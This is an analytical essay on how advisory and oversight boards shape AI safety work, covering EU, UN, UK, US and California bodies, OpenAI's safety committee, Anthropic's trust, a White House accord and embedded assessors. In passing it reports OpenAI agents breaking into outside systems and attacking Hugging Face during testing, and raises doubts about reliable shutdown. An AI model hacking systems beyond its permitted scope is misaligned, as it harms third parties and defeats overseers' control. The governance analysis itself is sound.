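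The forum gives most of its advice on request, but the Commission must consult it, among others, when asking standards bodies to write technical standards for AI and when drafting its own common specifications. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them accurate and robust, for example, and a standard can specify how accurate they must be and in which tests. Members who want to influence aims will probably achieve more through these consultations than with a general opinion on AI policy.

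At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the forum adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from the digital-rights group CDT Europe and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office presented topics on which it wanted advice, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents in small groups. A forum this large could hardly work otherwise, since hearing from all 174 members for two minutes each would take almost six hours. But small groups make it important who chooses the question and who writes the summary.

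ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) criticises the forum's membership and the delay in appointing it. ECNL, which campaigns for the rights of non-profit organisations and has a member on the forum, counted 36 non-profits among the 174 members, about a fifth. That doesn't necessarily breach the balance rule, since academics are also non-commercial. The complaint about timing is stronger. The Commission finished choosing members nine months after applications closed, and in the meantime it worked on guidelines for banned and high-risk systems without the forum's advice. A board required by law can't give advice until it has members, so a statute should set a deadline for appointing the first ones.

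### The UN panel that may not prescribe

The UN had two boards in succession. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which didn't require a vote of the member states. It had 39 members from governments, companies, universities and charities. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, recounts that the body spent almost a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that they lacked a shared scientific basis. It recommended a scientific panel. In September 2024 governments agreed to create one, and the Advisory Body's work ended.

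The panel may not tell governments what to do, although the Advisory Body that proposed it could. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments gave the panel's 40 members the job of summarising existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has long used a similar phrase for its own reports. The AI panel must leave out military AI, and it can add briefs on particular topics.

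The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. In their first draft, dated 19 March 2025, they asked for "evidence-based scientific assessments". Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, took this to mean that the panel's work should be technical rather than political. But they also wanted one of its working groups to propose thresholds for judging capabilities and risks, which comes close to writing part of a regulator's mandate. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the explicit limit first appeared in the draft of 4 June.

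On 17 July the ambassadors circulated a fourth revision and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). The text changed again before the General Assembly adopted it on 26 August, so at least one government probably objected. One change was a new rule allowing no more than two members of the same nationality. The limit on prescribing did not change. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so there is no roll call to show which governments had insisted on that limit.

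The UN's AI panel may have been barred from making recommendations in exchange for freedom from government editing. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. For AI, Morse and colleagues suggested a milder procedure, in which a council of 40 states could change the report's wording by a two-thirds majority. The final resolution contains neither procedure, and the UN describes the panel's findings as free from UN review or approval. Governments that cannot edit a report have more reason to forbid recommendations in it. For readers who want to know what the experts think, a report without recommendations is probably better than one that governments can edit.

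The panel can still influence aims, as its September brief on the OpenAI incident shows. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Anyone writing a regulator's mandate can copy that definition. The panel also found that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, and it reviewed practices from other dangerous industries, such as incident reporting in aviation. Individual members can call for changes more directly. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, said in the UN's announcement that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

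The panel can't make recommendations. It could report how often each model succeeds in the hospital test, but it could not advise governments to set the threshold at five successes out of 50, or to deal with hospitals before biased hiring software. Governments therefore have nothing to accept or refuse, and a ministry can welcome the brief without changing anything. This also means that nobody can calculate an adoption rate for the panel or impose the usual duty to respond to it.

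### Britain: ministers' boards

No statute establishes the AI Security Institute or its advisory board. Conservative ministers created both in 2023, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the institute and its chair. In February 2025, Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, narrowed the institute's aims, and the board apparently played no public part in the change.

The board was badly placed to defend those aims even if it had wanted to, because most of its founding members were government insiders. An intelligence chief, for example, can warn a minister in private but cannot easily criticise him in public. The three outsiders had no right to publish an opinion on a change of aims, and no waiting period gave them time to write one.

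The Government Digital Service's Responsible AI Advisory Panel has clearer rules but not much more power. Its terms of reference, published in July 2025, describe it as an "informal stakeholder group" whose advice is not binding. The panel draws up its own work programme, subject to discussion with the minister and a senior official. It may examine government AI projects in detail, unless they have a high security classification, and the minister can ask a project's staff to bring their problems to the panel. But this review is not mandatory, so the panel may never hear about a bad project.

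Members are unpaid and work one or two hours a month. Together, the 15 of them contribute at most 360 hours a year, about a fifth of one full-time job, for a remit that covers AI across government. In that time they could examine a few projects properly or many superficially. The quorum of six was at least half of the 8 to 12 members originally planned, but is only 40 percent of the current panel.

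Ministers attend the panel's meetings, which gives members direct access to someone who can act on their advice. However, some members may speak less freely in front of the minister, who will decide whether the panel continues after its first one-year term and a review by officials. The access also depends on who holds the job. The terms of reference name Feryal Clark as the minister who would attend, but by the first meeting, on 2 March 2026, the panel was dealing with Ian Murray, according to the Government Digital Service, although the same party was still in power.

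### The United States: one committee in law, one by order

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in a law that took effect in January 2021. The committee advises the president and the federal office that coordinates AI policy, on subjects ranging from American competitiveness to police use of AI. Its first 27 members, from companies, universities and non-profits, joined in 2022. A president cannot abolish the committee alone, but the commerce secretary appoints its members, so an administration that doesn't want their advice can choose friendlier members or leave seats empty.

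In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up the AI Safety and Security Board, and the department announced the board's 22 members the following April. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with civil-rights leaders, academics and elected officials. The board advised on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. In November 2024 the department published a framework, written with the board's help, that set out voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators.

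On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order. The same day, the department's acting head ended all memberships of its advisory committees, ending the board after nine months. Several of the board's famous members ran companies that the new administration was keen to work with, but they had little reason to fight for the board because they could talk to the president without it. The civil-rights groups had more to lose from its closure but less influence with the administration.

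With little federal regulation, some of the work has moved to the states. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order on AI and named four experts to advise on the recommendations it requires. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists them:

- Jason Goldman, who led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years and later ran digital strategy at the White House
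- Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute

The advisers form a temporary group with one task rather than a standing board. They are considering a proposal that would place independent examiners inside frontier AI companies to verify safety frameworks and assess the companies' own evaluations. Another proposal would require companies to develop an emergency shut-off, or "kill switch", for their most capable models. The order also calls for recommendations on whether the state's definition of a critical safety incident should cover loss of control, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

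Newsom had therefore chosen most of the aims before he named the experts. They can still influence the permitted actions, where much of the difficulty is. Somebody has to decide who may use the switch, on what evidence, and whether it must also stop copies of the model that run outside the company. Goldman said the order raises the question of "whether a model can be reliably shut down". If it can't, the experts' most useful advice to the governor would be that engineers cannot guarantee the shutdown that a law requiring a switch is meant to provide.

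Newsom leaves office in January 2027, less than four months after he named the group, and his successor can withdraw the order with a signature. A law based on the group's advice would be much harder to undo, so the experts have good reason to finish early and write something legislators can use.

### Which boards survive a change of government

| Board | What created it | Who can end it | Next vulnerable moment |
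|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | AI Act | EU legislators | All members' terms end in mid-2028 |
| EU Advisory Forum | AI Act | EU legislators | First terms end in 2028 |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | General Assembly | Review in the session that opens in September 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute's board | Ministers' decision | A minister | Any time |
| UK Responsible AI Advisory Panel | Terms of reference | A minister | Review in March 2027 |
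| US National AI Advisory Committee | Act of Congress | Congress | Each round of appointments |
| US AI Safety and Security Board | Presidential order | Homeland Security, in 2025 | None: it has closed |
| California's expert group | Governor's order | The governor | New governor in January 2027 |

There isn't much evidence, because only the British and American boards have been through a change of government. Of the two without a statute, the British board survived and the American one didn't. Labour kept the British institute because it wanted the institute's scarce technical staff to go on testing models. The American board came from an order that Trump had campaigned against, and it had no testers or laboratory that his officials would have missed. A board without a statute seems safest when the next government will need the body it advises and the public doesn't associate the board with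 one politician.

A statute protects a board from sudden closure, as it did the American reactor committee in 2025, but it can let the executive decide much of how the board works. The AI Act guarantees that the Scientific Panel exists and can issue alerts. A Commission regulation sets the panel's size, the majority needed for an alert and the two-week deadline, and the Commission can amend that regulation after consulting a committee of member states. A future Commission that disliked alerts could raise the majority to two thirds, or 40 votes, without asking the European Parliament to change the Act.

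Appointments are the other weak point. All 60 members' terms end together, so the Commission could replace the whole panel in one round. If 20 seats came up every eight months, a hostile Commission would need 16 months from the first round to the last. The regulation has a reserve list of qualified applicants, from which the Commission can replace members it dismisses. A stronger rule would fill empty seats from that list automatically if the Commission had not acted within 90 days. Such a rule would also help the US committee, because its seats would be filled even if the commerce secretary were reluctant to make appointments.

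## Boards above the safety staff of frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies employ many of the people who test the most capable models, and no minister decides what those people test for. Executives normally set the safety staff's aims, but the directors can overrule the executives, and whoever elects the directors can replace them. OpenAI has given a few of its outside directors a say over releases, while Anthropic lets outsiders choose most of its directors. In September 2026, both companies also promised to let in outside auditors and researchers, who may see far more of the safety staff's daily work than a director does.

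### OpenAI's committee of directors

OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and at first it could only make recommendations to the full board. Its four original members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. When Zico Kolter joined a few months later, the other members were Altman, the board's chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, according to OpenAI. Altman and Taylor have since left the committee, and Kolter has become its chair. The committee now has final authority over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

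The committee's members are directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing the plan, and OpenAI made commitments to them about how it would run the new company. O'Brien reported in his 2025 profile of Kolter that OpenAI had promised to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. Kolter would sit on the foundation's board but only observe meetings of the company's board.

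These undertakings give two attorneys general, who are elected officials outside OpenAI, some say in how it oversees safety. They are harder to drop than an internal policy because OpenAI would have to go back to the attorneys general. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company do so. Altman has since said that OpenAI will delay its share sale until it can "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

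A committee of directors is only partly external, because its members do not work for OpenAI but share responsibility for the organisation whose products they can stop. The foundation also owns a large stake in the company. If the committee holds back a profitable model, that stake may lose value and the foundation may have less to give away. Taylor chairs both the foundation's board and the company's, so the committee's members regularly attend meetings led by the chair of the company's board. An outside adviser who disagreed could resign and publish the reasons, but directors usually have to keep board business confidential.

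Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 made the committee more independent in one respect. As he joined, he said publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation specifies that he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is one of five committee members if nobody has left since November 2025. If the committee decides by majority, he needs two other members to agree with him to stop anything.

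Outsiders do not know whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether it had, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI released its Astra model in the week before Christiano's appointment, after its agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the committee also had the final say on that release and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the break-ins. He may have demanded strict safeguards first or approved the model without changes. OpenAI could settle such questions without revealing secrets by publishing each year how many releases the committee reviewed and how many it delayed.

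The break-ins also show a limit to any power over releases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them, so a committee that only decided on releases would have acted too late. The foundation says the committee oversees safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", which should include testing, but the members can only oversee those practices if someone tells them what is going on. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the executives didn't pass those warnings on, the committee had no reason to step in. A rule that staff must send serious warnings to Kolter and to their managers on the same day would have helped the committee more than another power.

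### Anthropic's trust and its one share

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company created a special class of shares, Class T, which only the trust may hold and which lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the trust's designers, describes a gradual transfer in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

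The trust influences the safety staff's work only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how the trust picks most of the directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to train and release models. In its stock-market filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

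Suppose the trustees want the safety staff to test whether models help people attack hospitals. They can advise the chief executive to add the test. If he refuses, they can ask the directors to instruct him, and if the directors also refuse, the trustees can replace them. Replacing directors over a single test would be drastic, so the trustees probably have to rely on persuasion except in a crisis. Anthropic designed the trust for crises. The company wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, but that they could, for example, make sure its leaders had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks.

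Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with" the company, so it can comment on a candidate but has no vote. Anthropic's directors chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, and only one of them, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October 2026. By then his colleagues were Ben Bernanke, Chris Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the fifth seat was empty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The original five included an alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, but none of the current four made a career in AI research. They can judge whether an executive is being evasive, but they need someone else to assess the quality of a safety test.

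The filing sets out who votes on what. Anthropic has five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | What the votes decide |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes, including on the other directors |
| E | Employees | Certain specified protections |
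| A | Public investors and others, including the co-founders | The remaining 49.9 percent of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Together, the trust and the co-founders can choose every director. If the co-founders can't reach a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. Their share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

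The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. Impatient investors will not be able to vote the directors out, but they can sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt the co-founders and any employees who own stock.

### Can anyone overrule the trustees?

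Anthropic announced in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. The company justified this by calling the trust an experiment and saying that a first design is rarely right. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but the announcement did not give the percentages. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

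A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reached a rather different view after its author read the company's charter. On that reading, the Class T stock lasts until the trust decides to convert it, and Anthropic cannot take away the trust's power while the stock exists. The author was surprised by this and called it "crazy". The charter also gave the trust five calendar days to intervene before anyone sold or transferred shares carrying half or more of the votes, which is very little time for part-time trustees who may first have to find a lawyer.

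The two posts discussed a charter that predates the filing. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the new document, that the co-founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. In 2023 the override looked like a safeguard for investors. If Mowshowitz is right, the people whose work the trust is supposed to check now largely control it. It would still be hard to get both groups to agree, since the employees include the safety staff, who might well back the trustees in a dispute about safety.

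Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its current membership supports this view. Anthropic would probably answer that it created the trust for good governance. It argued in 2023 that ordinary company law makes directors answer only to stockholders, and that directors who also answer to the trust have a reason to weigh the public's interests. Fortune discusses an academic paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but does not credit Anthropic with solving the underlying conflict between mission and profit.

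The public now knows much more about the trust because the filing disclosed who holds which votes. Four days earlier, Bilanz had described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. What the trustees have asked for matters more to outsiders than who votes, but their advice to the company is apparently not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they have ever objected to a model or asked for a new safety test.

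The trust's purpose is also hard to enforce. The trust is meant to see that Anthropic balances stockholders' interests with the public's and develops AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", but experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". The trustees could prepare by writing down now, while little money depends on it, which test results would make them replace a director.

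### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until the White House published them in early December, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

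| Layer | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
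| Independent committee of the company's directors | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that someone fixes any faults | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layers are sensible, and companies in other industries use much the same arrangement for their accounts. But a financial auditor checks the books against accounting rules that somebody else wrote, and the accord contains no such rules for AI. Each company is to have its own "minimum internal standards" in place by the end of January, a month after hiring the auditor who will check them.

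Under the invented mandate, five successful break-ins out of 50 in the hospital test are enough to delay a release. A company that writes its own standard could set the limit at 25. If its model succeeds 20 times, an honest auditor has to report that the model passed and that the controls worked as designed. A competitor with a limit of five would fail the same model, and both companies would have kept their promise to the White House.

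The accord does not specify who may act as an auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it sets no qualifications and does not explain what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but she has a point. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, ask it to check only two of them and announce a clean result. This would be harder if the committee of directors chose the auditor and agreed the scope, and if the company published the standard before the audit began.

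Even that committee may not be very independent, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace any of its directors. OpenAI's safety committee seems a natural choice for the fourth layer, although it belongs to the foundation's board rather than the company's.

Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and the signatories said only that it might eventually make sense to make the measures law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said correctly that the companies were "accepting responsibility", though they also kept the right to decide what they are responsible for.

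### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The accord's auditor is the clearest documented source of outside input on the safety staff's work at Google, Meta and xAI. No outside board with a say over that staff appears in published accounts of the accord, though a company could have one without announcing it. Google's 2019 advisory council and DeepMind's panel of health reviewers have not existed for years. Meta's Oversight Board does not set the aims of the people who test Meta's models.

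Microsoft did not sign the accord. Its AETHER committee gives a voice to employees but not to outsiders. Microsoft also helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the forum is not an outside board either, because it is made up of competing companies.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wants the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. But they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, since a delay for one company gives the others time to catch up, so someone who sells no models would have to supply the test itself.

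### The industry's own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up an organisation that could write such tests, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body in July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies at first wanted the federal government to take part. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they decided to go ahead without government oversight after a draft presidential order failed to win enough support in the administration.

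The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but the comparison overstates SAFA's authority. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. A company could presumably refuse to join SAFA or leave after a bad result, and Stan (2026) found in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

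A Chinese account of the plan, by 李佳, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the names under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser:

- Sriram Krishnan, until June 2026 an adviser on AI in Trump's White House
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an investor
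- Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as a possible scientific adviser
- Paul Christiano, also as a possible scientific adviser

Some of them had not yet heard from the organisers. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

The list mixes Republicans and Democrats, which would help SAFA survive a change of government. But Christiano would help write the tests for OpenAI's models while sitting on the committee that decides whether to release those models. METR might want SAFA's approval as an auditor while its founder advised on who should get it. Both could recuse themselves, but SAFA would then lose its scientific adviser for some of its most important decisions.

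SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, approve auditors and turn the companies' voluntary promises into detailed standards. That last task would give the companies a strong influence over the aims, because the standards would start from promises they drafted. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some tests, but part of the group thinks it lacks the resources to do enough.

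SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need testing. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably not take part in the first round. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to these competitors. The organisers would be deciding whether their rivals have to pay for expensive tests, so outsiders should at least have a majority on the committee that sets the threshold.

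The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it does not appear to have opened by early December. The accord's signatories therefore have to hire their auditors before SAFA can approve any, and probably before it has published a standard for the auditors to use. If SAFA opens in the spring, the signatories will have to choose whether to keep their existing auditors and standards or start again.

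### Researchers inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving teams of outsiders "employee-like access" so that they could verify that a company follows its own safety practices. Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI that month. This is closer access than auditors usually have when they work through a checklist and write a report. Someone who can ask an engineer in person what went wrong last week may learn things that never reach a board.

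OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, under which staff from four research organisations would become "embedded assessors" with access to some of its internal models and training processes. Researchers quickly objected that this was much less than Altman had promised, as MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

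Apollo Research, one of the four, says its assessors may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer who wanted to report that her manager had ignored a warning would therefore probably say nothing, because the company would have to know that she was talking to the assessors.

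OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and they can use a procedure for getting a statement from OpenAI about anything they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

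Some limits are reasonable. Slack messages contain customers' data, personal matters and trade secrets, and an assessor who works with several companies could carry an idea from one to another, even by accident. OpenAI could address most of these risks by having assessors sign the same confidentiality agreements as employees and by keeping a few channels closed. The rule on conversations is harder to justify, because the company already trusts those employees with the same secrets. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", but the rule mainly protects OpenAI from the surprises that assessors are there to find.

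Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators too, and Mowshowitz notes that it plans to do this alone, whereas it wants any slowdown in development to apply to the whole industry. In November, outside researchers at METR had already published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. According to MPR News, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI by itself, and it prompted calls for regulation. Anthropic evidently let METR learn enough to publish findings unfavourable to the company. That is better evidence of access than a promise, though it concerns one question rather than the company's safety work as a whole.

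Neither company's assessors can change a decision. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix what the testers find. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier AI companies to admit outside evaluators. A legal right of entry would stop a company from ending the programme after a bad report, but Congress would still have to decide whom the evaluators may talk to and what must happen when they find a serious fault.

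OpenAI could fix part of this without waiting for Congress by letting the assessors report directly to Kolter's committee, rather than through the managers whose work they are assessing. The committee can stop a release but depends on others for information. The assessors could provide that information, though they cannot stop a release themselves. For example, if an assessor found that a new model had broken into 20 of the 50 simulated hospitals, the committee's five members would know the same day and could hold the model back.

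## How recommendations reach the staff at Meta

Outsiders can often trace a recommendation from Meta's Oversight Board to the engineers who acted on it, which they can't do with advice from OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees. The board publishes its opinions, Meta answers every recommendation in public, and both report on progress. The board judges posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads rather than AI models, but several of its cases concern AI-made or doctored videos, and no other outside board in this field has such a long published record.

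### A trust, a company and 20 members

Meta, then called Facebook, set up the board in 2019 after a series of scandals. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on it, mentions two of them in Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino's podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026): Cambridge Analytica's misuse of users' data and Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The board now has 20 members.

The trust that pays for the board is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back. The trust owns Oversight Board LLC, which employs the staff and contracts with the members. By contract, Meta must carry out the board's rulings on posts unless that would break the law, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden* (2024). If Meta's managers dislike a ruling, they can't dismiss the members who voted for it.

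Meta can decline to pay for later years, though. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. In 2026 it added enough to keep the board running through 2028, according to board co-chair Paolo Carozza in *META REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO OVERSIGHT BOARD WITH ADDITIONAL FUNDING*. Carozza did not give the amount. Meta also renewed its promises to refer difficult cases, answer the board's questions and respond publicly to its recommendations. Funding the board for several years at a time protects its members from a manager's passing displeasure, but the board still depends on Meta to renew the funding.

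The board measures Meta's decisions against two sets of standards. It first asks whether Meta correctly applied its own content rules, which Yoshino compares to statutes. It then asks whether the rules themselves respect international human rights law, much as a court might test a statute against a constitution. Human rights treaties bind states rather than companies, but in 2021 Meta adopted a policy that commits it to respecting human rights. The board applies a three-part test to restrictions on speech: the rule must be clear, it must serve a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

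### A doctored video of President Biden

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second video of Joe Biden. In the original footage, Biden puts an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had told him to put it. The posted video looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately, and the caption called him a paedophile.

Another user reported the post as hate speech, and Meta's system closed the report without anyone looking at it. The user appealed, and a human reviewer left the post up. The user then appealed to the board, which took the case in October 2023, according to a Reuters story carried by 21st Century Chronicle.

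The board chose the Biden video because it wanted to examine Meta's rule on manipulated videos before the 2024 elections, not to limit the damage from one post, which had fewer than 30 views and no shares. Meta removed a manipulated video only if someone had made it with AI and it showed people saying words they had never said, and the Biden video met neither condition.

The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) describes how a panel of five members prepared the decision. Meta answered all eight of the panel's written questions, and the public submitted 49 comments. The panel also consulted academics and civil-society groups and commissioned outside research. A majority of the whole board then had to approve the text. Some members wanted the video removed because they thought that false evidence of a serious crime was not protected speech.

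On 5 February 2024 the board ruled that the post could stay. The ruling was binding, but the post was already up, so nobody at Meta had to act on it.

The board's criticism of the rule had more effect. It found that Meta had published the rule in two places with different wording, one of which contained an apparent error, so users could not be sure what it prohibited. Meta had given no aim beyond preventing people from being misled, which the board did not accept as a sufficient reason to restrict speech. Protecting the right to vote would be a sufficient reason, but a label could often do that without removing anything. The board made three recommendations:

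- Extend the rule to audio and to videos of people doing things they never did, whatever tools the maker used.
- Set out in a single policy which harms the rule is meant to prevent.
- Stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule, and instead put a label on every identical copy.

The board attached a test for completion to each recommendation. For example, it would count the last one as done when Meta had launched the labels and supplied data on how often it had applied them in the first 90 days. These tests are much better drafted than the London police panel's condition on bias, because Meta and the board could at least agree on what to look for.

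### From the reply to the label

Meta must respond within 60 days. It answered on 5 April 2024, 60 days after the decision, and marked all three recommendations "implementing in full".

Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden* does not name the teams that took on the work, but the recommendations required different groups of staff. Policy staff had to rewrite the section on misinformation. Engineers had to build the labels, as well as software to detect the signals that some AI tools leave in their images. Whoever enforced the old rule had to stop removing videos under it. That may have been a small group, since only specialist teams enforce some of Meta's rules that require extra context, but the board could not tell whether this was one of those rules.

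The board also gives guidance while these teams work. In 2022 it set up a working group on implementation, according to Meta (2023), and Meta considers the group's guidance when it revises its commitments. Sometimes Meta's staff go to the board first. In March 2025 the team behind cross-check, a programme that gives certain accounts an extra review before Meta removes their posts, asked the board how to extend it to more users. Meta reports that the board steered the team towards a method it could sustain.

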